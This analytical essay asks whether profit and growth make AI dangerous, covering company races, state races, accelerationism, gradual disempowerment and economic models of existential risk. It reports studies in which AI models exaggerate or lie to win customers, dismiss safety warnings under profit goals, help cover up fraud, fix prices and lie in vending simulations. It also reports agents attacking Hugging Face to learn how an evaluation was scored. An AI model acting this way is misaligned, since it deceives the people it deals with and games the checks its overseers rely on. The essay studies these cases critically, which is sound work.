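In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions make the exception much narrower than matching whatever a rival does, but it still allows one company's carelessness to lower another's standards.

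The people who run these companies describe a similar race. In *An Alien Mind*, the post that Couldry quotes, Pachocki (2026) followed his remark about self-improving AI and the frontier by saying that he did not think researchers should collectively speed up AI research. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

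Some employees had stopped believing that their companies would act on such warnings. Jacobin reports that David Robinson, a safety officer at OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because they thought their employers were not taking the risk to human survival seriously. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety. The resignations are evidence that insiders saw a conflict between speed and safety, but they don't show how much of that conflict came from investors.

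Company warnings also deserve some scepticism. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their products could end humanity, they are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. This is good reason to give less weight to predictions of doom than to decisions that go against a company's interests. Seymour's argument is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise, since a company gains little prestige by admitting that it can't keep its word.

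### Decisions to hold back

Companies do sometimes slow down. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, and its safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In April, Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The simple race model does not account for a team that builds a stronger system and then withholds it.

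It is harder to say how much these decisions cost. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving the earlier model did not keep the company from competing for long. Restricting a dangerous product can also protect a company from lawsuits and embarrassment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

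In his November proposals, Amodei calls for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, which draws on Reuters. The company is therefore prepared to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

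Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, to $98.85, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. This is evidence that investors don't always favor the fastest possible development, but it is weak evidence. It covers a single morning's trading, and investors may have welcomed other parts of the announcement or seen how short the delay was. Karpf gives reasons to suspect that competition can even lead a company to favor a slowdown. He describes the industry as a race for market share and investors' cash, and points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applied to all companies would help to preserve the leader's position.

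A company can also lose money by being careless. In October 2023 a driverless car made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and fourteen months later General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Such losses give companies a commercial reason for safety, and so does public anxiety. Americans think by a wide margin that AI is moving too fast, according to *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). These incentives work best when the harm is visible, someone can trace it to the company responsible, and the company survives to pay. They would work worst for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. The threat of losses therefore can't deter it proportionately from an accident that might cost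 a hundred times as much.

Amodei thinks that companies can also compete to be safe, which he calls a "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. There is also some independent evidence of imitation, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy. Safety measures that are cheap and attract good staff can spread this way. But a long pause is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to make one. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy also requires Anthropic to stay near the front, which encourages its rivals to hurry.

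Company leaders have also asked governments for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government be able to block those that present unacceptable risks. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Pachocki wants widely mandated safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. These requests are evidence that companies don't resist every restraint, but they still fit the race model closely, because a team trapped in the equilibrium would want somebody to impose the rule that it can't follow alone without falling behind.

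### Is profit the underlying misalignment?

Nick Couldry draws a more radical conclusion from the same events. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI is becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. Couldry thinks this alone should be reason enough to stop. Pachocki proposed only to control the pace, which Couldry attributes to the system Pachocki works in. He argues in Jacobin that a profound misalignment with human life is inevitable when companies develop extraordinarily powerful computing almost entirely for economic ends.

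The technical literature can miss that the need for revenue and capital can lead a laboratory to behave dangerously even when it is full of people who sincerely worry about safety. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", wording that gives Couldry some support.

Couldry's reading of Pachocki is less convincing. He says Pachocki's reason for continuing was economic competitiveness, but the sentence he relies on is about remaining at the frontier of *research*, a word Couldry omits. Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other people's AI. Pachocki may have had profit in mind too, since an executive would be unlikely to give it as a reason for risking human survival, but the essay doesn't establish that it was his motive.

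The claim of inevitability is also too strong. Couldry mentions that OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, but doubts that companies will make similar decisions under greater pressure, for example just before Anthropic sells its shares. Anthropic delayed its next training run only after the sale, so its decision doesn't show what a company would do under that pressure. A longer delay by a company that was short of money and falling behind its competitors would be a far better test.

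Couldry's broad definition of capitalism is also a problem. If it includes rivalry between states, then evidence that states race each other can never count against his theory. To find out whether the pursuit of profit is necessary for dangerous races, we need to look at races in which nobody was trying to make a profit.

### Races between states

The early Soviet and British nuclear programmes took serious risks even though no shareholder stood to gain. The Soviet Union hurried to match the American bomb when it built its first plutonium works, at Mayak in the Urals. From 1949 the plant dumped radioactive waste into the river Techa, although villagers downstream drank the water. In Britain, the government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international ban on testing could prevent it. Staff at the state-owned Windscale site also used its plutonium reactors to make tritium, which reduced the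 reactors' safety margins. In October 1957 one of them caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. The Soviet government did pursue economic growth, but it built the bomb for military reasons.

The existence of a rival does not fully explain the American atomic bomb programme. The United States started it for fear of a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb after Germany had surrendered. A large project acquires money, staff and new purposes, and can outlive the threat that justified it. If one AI company stopped, the others might well find new reasons to continue.

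Governments now describe AI in similar strategic terms, and so do the companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects powerful AI to be the dominant source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Anthropic has argued that democracies must keep their lead over China in computing power. In the race model, these beliefs put enmity close to 1, or possibly above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. A race between states could be more dangerous than one between companies, because losing a war is usually more frightening than losing market share.

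Commercial rivalry explains American companies' reluctance to delay AI development briefly on their own much better than competition with China does. Rivalry between states is a serious obstacle to longer delays. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz, he also thinks America's lead is large enough for its companies to take reasonable precautions. If America is several months ahead, a 60-day delay will not give China the lead, but it could benefit another American company.

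Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. He would have the United States resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

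Rival states have reached limited agreements before. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, and in 1963 they agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But nuclear explosions are easier to detect than AI training runs, and neither superpower had to persuade private investors to wait.

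### Effective accelerationism

O'Neill and his co-authors also attribute the speed of AI development to accelerationism, the belief that the way out of the problems created by capitalism and technology is to intensify both. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", the version that became popular in Silicon Valley, want fast, unconstrained development, especially of AI. O'Neill and colleagues list some of their main claims: everything good comes from growth, free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, human wants are infinite, and society should let intelligence and energy use feed each other without limit. Much of this closely follows venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

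O'Neill and his co-authors worry most about the movement's faith in markets. They accuse it of trying to manage a 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. The movement's beliefs directly link AI to the pursuit of growth for its own sake. The study's diagnosis would look much stronger if people who held these beliefs were setting the pace of AI development.

The leading companies don't behave much like committed accelerationists, who would want to go faster whether or not anyone else did. Anthropic promises stricter safety if its rivals match it, Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. People who say these things and keep accelerating are behaving as if they were caught in a race. Their words may be partly for show, but a committed accelerationist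 would have little reason to say such things even for show.

A milder optimism probably does play a part. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes this will think that each year of delay lets people die who could have been saved, and would hurry even at a charity with no competitors. But people who want rapid progress don't always oppose restraint. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, writes "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", presenting pacing as the quicker route in the end.

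Accelerationist ideas may have influenced government rules more than AI laboratories. Anthropic blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" when it loosened its safety policy, and said that government policy had shifted towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". This is the best evidence so far for the study's view of growth as a goal, because a government that puts growth first may decline to impose the common rules that would let companies slow down together. But Anthropic also named competitiveness, and a government that cared only about staying ahead of China could refuse the same rules.

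## Would AI built for profit pursue profit at people's expense?

Companies in a race might release a dangerous AI system out of haste. O'Neill and colleagues also make the bolder claim that the system itself would adopt the economy's goals. If people develop AGI in an economy geared towards endless growth, they write, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". They don't explain how the AI would acquire this goal from the economy.

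### What developers train AI to do

A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude starts by learning to predict text. Developers give it a passage and have it assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. They then adjust the model to reduce its loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training text contains plenty of enthusiasm for economic growth as well as the works of degrowth scholars, and a model can learn to predict both without adopting the aims of either.

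Developers then train the model to give answers that people like. Human raters, or another AI model that applies written principles, compare pairs of answers. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Finally, developers reward the model for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes tests or solving a maths problem.

GDP is not one of these rewards, and it would make a very poor one. Statisticians typically publish it once a quarter for a whole country, so a developer could never tell which of a model's billions of answers had raised it.

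Economic aims could still reach an AI system less directly. A developer could reward it for making sales, a user could tell it to make money, or the market could favour whichever systems earn the most. But these are business aims, and they can conflict with economic growth. When companies form a cartel, they raise prices and sell less, so profits rise while output falls. An AI that pursued only profit could therefore be bad for GDP.

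### Training AI to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers reward a model for winning customers, votes or attention. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, the model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 real products. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different life stories and chose the pitch each would prefer. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning pitches and the reasoning behind them. In a version called "text feedback", they also trained it to predict what the customers were thinking. They repeated the process with campaign statements and social media posts.

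The training made the models more persuasive. When real people compared pitches Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But the models became less honest in most of the tests, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing changed the death toll from 78 to 80.

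The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
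| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

These changes are less dramatic than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% comes from Llama, whose rate of deceptive marketing rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The two figures also come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain in sales increased deception by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures similarly combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

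Some of the harms also depended on who was judging. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Disinformation in posts rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method.

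The experiment is good evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it exaggerate, but only weak evidence that the profit motive is the cause, because training a model to win votes led to the same kind of problem as training it to win customers. The simulated customers also had no way to check a claim or return a product. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might punish fabrications, which would make honesty more rewarding.

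AI agents in other markets also seem to behave worse when dishonesty earns them more. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in earlier research on agents that trade or negotiate. Even simple pricing programs, with no knowledge of human business culture, have learned to collude from payoffs alone. The paper proposes that marketplace operators change the incentives they control so that agents gain more by being honest.

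### Telling AI to make money

A company can tell an AI to seek profit without training it to do so. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight models the role of financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. Each model read a document containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator noted that they were still below the reporting threshold. In some trials, So also told the model that its primary objective was to maximise the company's profitability.

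The models recommended informing the board in 74.4% of trials without the profit objective and 60.5% with it. With the objective, they also accepted the reassuring explanation 6.8 percentage points more often and rated the same risk as less severe. They almost always acknowledged the danger in their written reasoning, but were more likely to use financial arguments to dismiss it when given the profit objective.

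Of these experiments, a follow-up comes closest to testing the idea that growth is a dangerous goal. In it, So gave four models different objectives and measured how much more often they dismissed the warning than they did with no objective.

| Objective | Increase in dismissals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Maximise growth | 9.7 |
| Maximise efficiency | 9.7 |
| Maximise profit | 8.3 |
| Use sound business judgment | 7.2 |
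| Pursue profit and safety | 6.4 |
| Pursue safety only | 0.6 |

Telling a model to pursue growth made it more careless, but the effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of the other business objectives, including efficiency and even "sound business judgment". The model was also told to pursue the growth of one company, and an instruction to raise a country's GDP might have a different effect.

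These were borderline cases in which a competent person could have reached either conclusion. When a document described a clear problem, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, every model flagged it, whatever its objective. The profit objective increased dismissals by more than 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but had no effect on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. All three models came from companies competing in the same economy, so a growth-oriented economy does not make such carelessness inevitable.

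Some models behave much worse in more extreme situations. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) told 16 models to protect a company's profitability, then tested whether they would help cover up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the trials, and seven did so systematically. Four resisted: Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2. But the experiment combined a profit goal with orders to commit a crime, so the models may have been obeying orders rather than pursuing profit.

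Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a longer simulation, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 turned its initial $500 into about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. reported that Andon Labs, which created the test, found that Claude had also fixed prices, lied to suppliers and lied to customers about refunds. According to BusinessDay, though, its instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. A person given the same instructions in a game might well behave the same way.

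A larger experiment used more neutral instructions. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of the simulation in which several models, typically four, compete for the same customers and can email each other. Their instructions were to run their businesses profitably, with no mention of deception or collusion. The researchers, one of whom works at Andon Labs, collected 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years. An AI judge classified each email, and a program checked its factual claims against the simulator's records.

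The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water. Agents that received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, which would raise a 12.6% chance to about 19%. The odds were similarly higher for agents running low on stock. These are correlations, but they suggest that a struggling business is more likely to cheat, and that cheating can spread.

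### Choosing the AI that earns the most

The market could favour ruthless AI even if no developer wanted to build it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than earlier models but also made less money. A business that looked only at the final balance would have preferred one of the earlier models. If enough customers chose this way, developers would have a financial reason to make the next model more like those earlier ones.

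The next model did behave more like them, although there is no evidence that sales were the reason. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 made up a cheaper offer while negotiating with a supplier, and planned to lock a competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

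Across many models, however, misconduct doesn't seem to explain higher profits. Li and colleagues found that a model's profit ranking did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails. Collusion can also backfire. In a July 2026 competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, slightly more than Claude Opus 5's $7,000 or so. Claude held the record for running a business alone, with an average of $11,182.

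Outside a simulation, fines, lawsuits and angry customers give companies a reason to avoid AI that cheats, but only if someone notices the cheating. The market could therefore favour systems whose misconduct is hard to detect, and honest buyers would be unable to avoid them.

No system in these experiments pursued profit without being asked or trained to. To sacrifice humanity for growth, a superintelligence would need a goal that persisted across tasks, plans for achieving it and the ability to resist correction. But the experiments do show that developers' safety training doesn't reliably stop a model from harming other people when someone gives it a commercial goal.

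AI agents can also do harm without any economic goal. After investigating the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, for example, METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation they were taking was scored. Nobody had asked them to earn money. A state laboratory or a workers' cooperative would also need to test its models and reward them for completing tasks, so the same thing could happen there. The incident does support one part of O'Neill and colleagues' reasoning, because it suggests that AI agents can pursue a measure of success, in this case a test score rather than profit, in ways that nobody wanted.

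### Whose goals should AI follow?

An AI that fixes prices may be doing what its owner wants. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) therefore distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

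"The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence" gives the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer. It succeeds, but it also makes them more politically polarised. If Mark finds out and does nothing, the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned. If he is dismayed, it is neither, even though the software and the harm are the same. Mark needs better engineering if he is dismayed, but if he is indifferent, someone else needs to impose a rule.

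Economists call harm of this kind an externality, meaning a cost to people who did not agree to it and receive no compensation. A selfish operator will use a system whenever it benefits them, but society gains only when that benefit is greater than the harm to other people. If Mark's system earns $10 million and does $15 million of damage, Mark will run it and society will be $5 million worse off. A tax of $15 million would make Mark stop, but would still allow a system that did the same damage and earned $20 million. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes where a ban would go too far, and bans for uses that society considers too harmful to allow.

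Society's goals are often unclear, however. Among three voters, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some reasonable conditions, no voting rule can always avoid such problems unless one person decides everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI respect preferences that people broadly share, such as avoiding human extinction. This is a difficulty for O'Neill and colleagues, who want AI to serve the goal of enough for everyone within planetary boundaries. Nearly everyone agrees that people need clean water, but they disagree widely about how much consumption is enough.

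Much of the economic alignment problem is a problem of social alignment, which Korinek and Balwit analysed four years earlier using ordinary welfare economics. Their remedies don't require a country to stop pursuing growth. A post-growth economy wouldn't automatically solve the problem either, since a cooperative could also use an AI that benefited its members and harmed their neighbours. But Korinek and Balwit assume that society can still impose rules on the people who operate AI, and AI might weaken that ability.

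### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument about the gradual loss of human power by asking why the economy serves people. Someone who wants a cup of coffee can usually buy one, although the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it have never thought about that person's welfare. They supply it because the customer has money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People are therefore both the main suppliers and the main customers.

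If competition pushed companies to replace their staff with AI, the share of income going to workers would fall and this circle would break. Unless governments redistributed far more than they do now, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. More of the economy would consist of companies selling chips, electricity and data centres to each other, with AI systems deciding what to buy. This could happen even if every system did what its operator asked.

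People might not become poorer at first. Suppose that output grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages would stay the same, but with such a small share of income, workers would have little influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI companies then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that the same wages no longer paid for food and housing.

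GDP would look excellent for much of this time, which supports O'Neill and colleagues' view that it is a bad measure of progress. The example gives less support to the view that growth causes the harm. If labour's share fell from 60% to 6% in an economy that had stopped growing, total wages would fall by 90%. A post-growth government would have to redistribute an enormous amount of income to offset this, with no extra output to draw on.

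Governments also rely on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and these people can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines to keep order would have less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil and can be less attentive to their people.

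"The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence" also explains why one part of society might not be able to rescue another. AI companies could use their growing wealth to lobby against rules that protect workers. If the government supported everyone with payments instead, people would depend on a government that had less and less need of them.

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo made a related argument in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), which O'Neill and colleagues cite as an early exception to post-growth researchers' neglect of AI. Pueyo used a thought experiment to argue that superintelligence would be more dangerous if it emerged under neoliberal policies, which leave as much as possible to markets. He warned that even economic elites would not be safe, because machines could outperform them in their own roles. Kulveit and colleagues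 similarly consider the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves.

Pueyo blames a particular kind of economic policy and recommends degrowth. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is broader, because a planned economy that no longer needed its workers could neglect them too. It also requires only AI that is more cost-effective than people at most kinds of work, not superintelligence. It is therefore a more plausible mechanism than an AI absorbing the goal of growth from the economy around it.

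### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that arguments like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and the history of technology has often taken unexpected turns. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

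Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think companies would use their money to influence public opinion, and AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they became effective. But people would probably lose their jobs before their votes, so millions would have both a reason to object and a way to do it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. During that first stage, employers would still need many workers, who could use their bargaining power to demand protection. How much protection they could win would depend partly on how long the stage lasted.

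*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that someone will receive the money from automation, and that people can choose to redistribute it because they will still be able to vote and regulate AI. This is a good reply to the claim that mass poverty is inevitable, but it is less convincing against Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that governments would keep respecting voters they no longer needed.

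People who lose influence may also be able to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and rules. On this view, disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, which would take much more than widespread automation. One practical test is whether a government could still replace an AI system it had come to rely on.

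Governments could also act before they lose the incentive to do so. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, recommends introducing such a tax early for this reason. To illustrate the danger, it wrongly claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are fairly rich, and their citizens have received generous benefits but have little say in how their rulers govern. They better illustrate relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably without much power.

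The proposed tax also has a drawback. The more money a government raised from AI, the less it would depend on its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve that dependence. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. That is encouraging, but Norway still needs most of its adults to work.

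## Does economic growth raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

O'Neill and colleagues think AI would be less dangerous in an economy that did not pursue growth. Economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue almost the opposite in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They find that faster technological progress across the whole economy usually improves humanity's chances of long-term survival, even when the new technologies are dangerous. Aschenbrenner also wrote the forecast of an intelligence explosion behind one of O'Neill and colleagues' GDP scenarios.

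### Less time in danger

Their argument uses three quantities:

- The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.
- Cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard rate over time.
- The probability of survival, S, equals e^(−X).

If the hazard rate is 0.2% a year for 50 years, cumulative risk is 0.1 and the probability of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Surviving the whole period means surviving every year of it, so multiplying together 50 annual survival probabilities of 0.998 gives almost the same answer. If society got through the same dangerous stage in 25 years, cumulative risk would be 0.05 and the probability of survival about 95%.

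The same reasoning applies whenever the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Let A be that level and v the speed at which it rises. A small advance, dA, takes dA ÷ v years, so

X = ∫ (δ(A) ÷ v) dA

Doubling the speed at any stage halves the risk from that stage, even if technology is becoming more dangerous. People living through the acceleration would see the annual risk rise sooner than expected, and might conclude that progress was making humanity less safe. They would be right about the next few years, but without the acceleration humanity would still have had to go through the dangerous stage, and would have spent longer in it. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down, although people more often argue for slowing down out of concern for the distant future.

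Stopping growth altogether would be the worst choice under these assumptions. If technology stayed forever at a level that carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. Even returning to the safer world of 1924 would not help for long, since people would have to live through the 20th century's nuclear standoffs again.

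The argument works only if technology eventually makes the world very safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at some point, whether or not progress briefly speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore need a reason to expect the hazard to fall that far.

### Why richer societies may be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth can eventually lower risk because richer people are willing to pay more for safety. When people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them, so they accept dangerous technologies that raise their living standards. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose by dying. They become willing to ban profitable but risky technologies, or to pay for protection such as systems that detect new diseases. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Trammell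 and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses an earlier version of the model to explain that faster growth brings more risk each year, but for fewer years.

In the 2024 version, an imaginary planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Long-term survival is possible in the model only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, people still value extra consumption so much that the planner never makes the world safe enough.

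Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case in which γ is 1.5 and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years. In this case, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. They took the 0.1% rate from the economics of climate change, where it is well known, and chose the date of the peak to make the illustration clear, so the simulation is not a forecast.

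Aschenbrenner's original model, from 2020, tied the hazard to consumption. A forum *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism says that technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. In the newer model, better technology raises the hazard directly unless society pays to reduce it. With the numbers in the simulation, the hazard is proportional to

C² ÷ A

where C is what society consumes and A is the most it could consume with its technology. If technology and consumption both double, the hazard doubles. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, the hazard halves, because society has spent the whole gain on safety.

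Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is more favourable to post-growth than their conclusion suggests. The safest society in the model would keep improving technology while holding consumption steady. Their planner doesn't choose this, because people want to consume more. But if people in a rich country decided they already had enough, they could start putting all their gains into safety sooner. GDP might still rise, since it includes spending on safety, but raising it would no longer be the goal.

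### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger a planner should accept in exchange for growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year that people use it, and the planner has to decide when to stop using it.

Americans' willingness to pay for small reductions in their risk of dying implies that they value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of around $40,000. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, while another year of AI brings a gain of 10%, so the planner continues. As people become richer, the value of life rises compared with consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the loss equals the gain and the planner stops.

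How soon that happens depends on γ:

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone if γ is 1, but stops using the AI after less than five years if γ is 2. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12% of consumption, so the planner never uses the AI at any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but the table still shows how much the decision depends on the value of extra consumption, even among people who agree about the danger.

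Post-growth economists doubt that further growth does much for people who are already well off, which amounts to believing that γ is high. If they are right, rich countries should accept very little extinction risk for the sake of growth, though this doesn't show that growth causes the risk. Poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption, so they could reasonably accept more risk.

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth doesn't change the answer much. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, the average American's wellbeing is now 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. A single gamble between infinite wealth and extinction would be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven.

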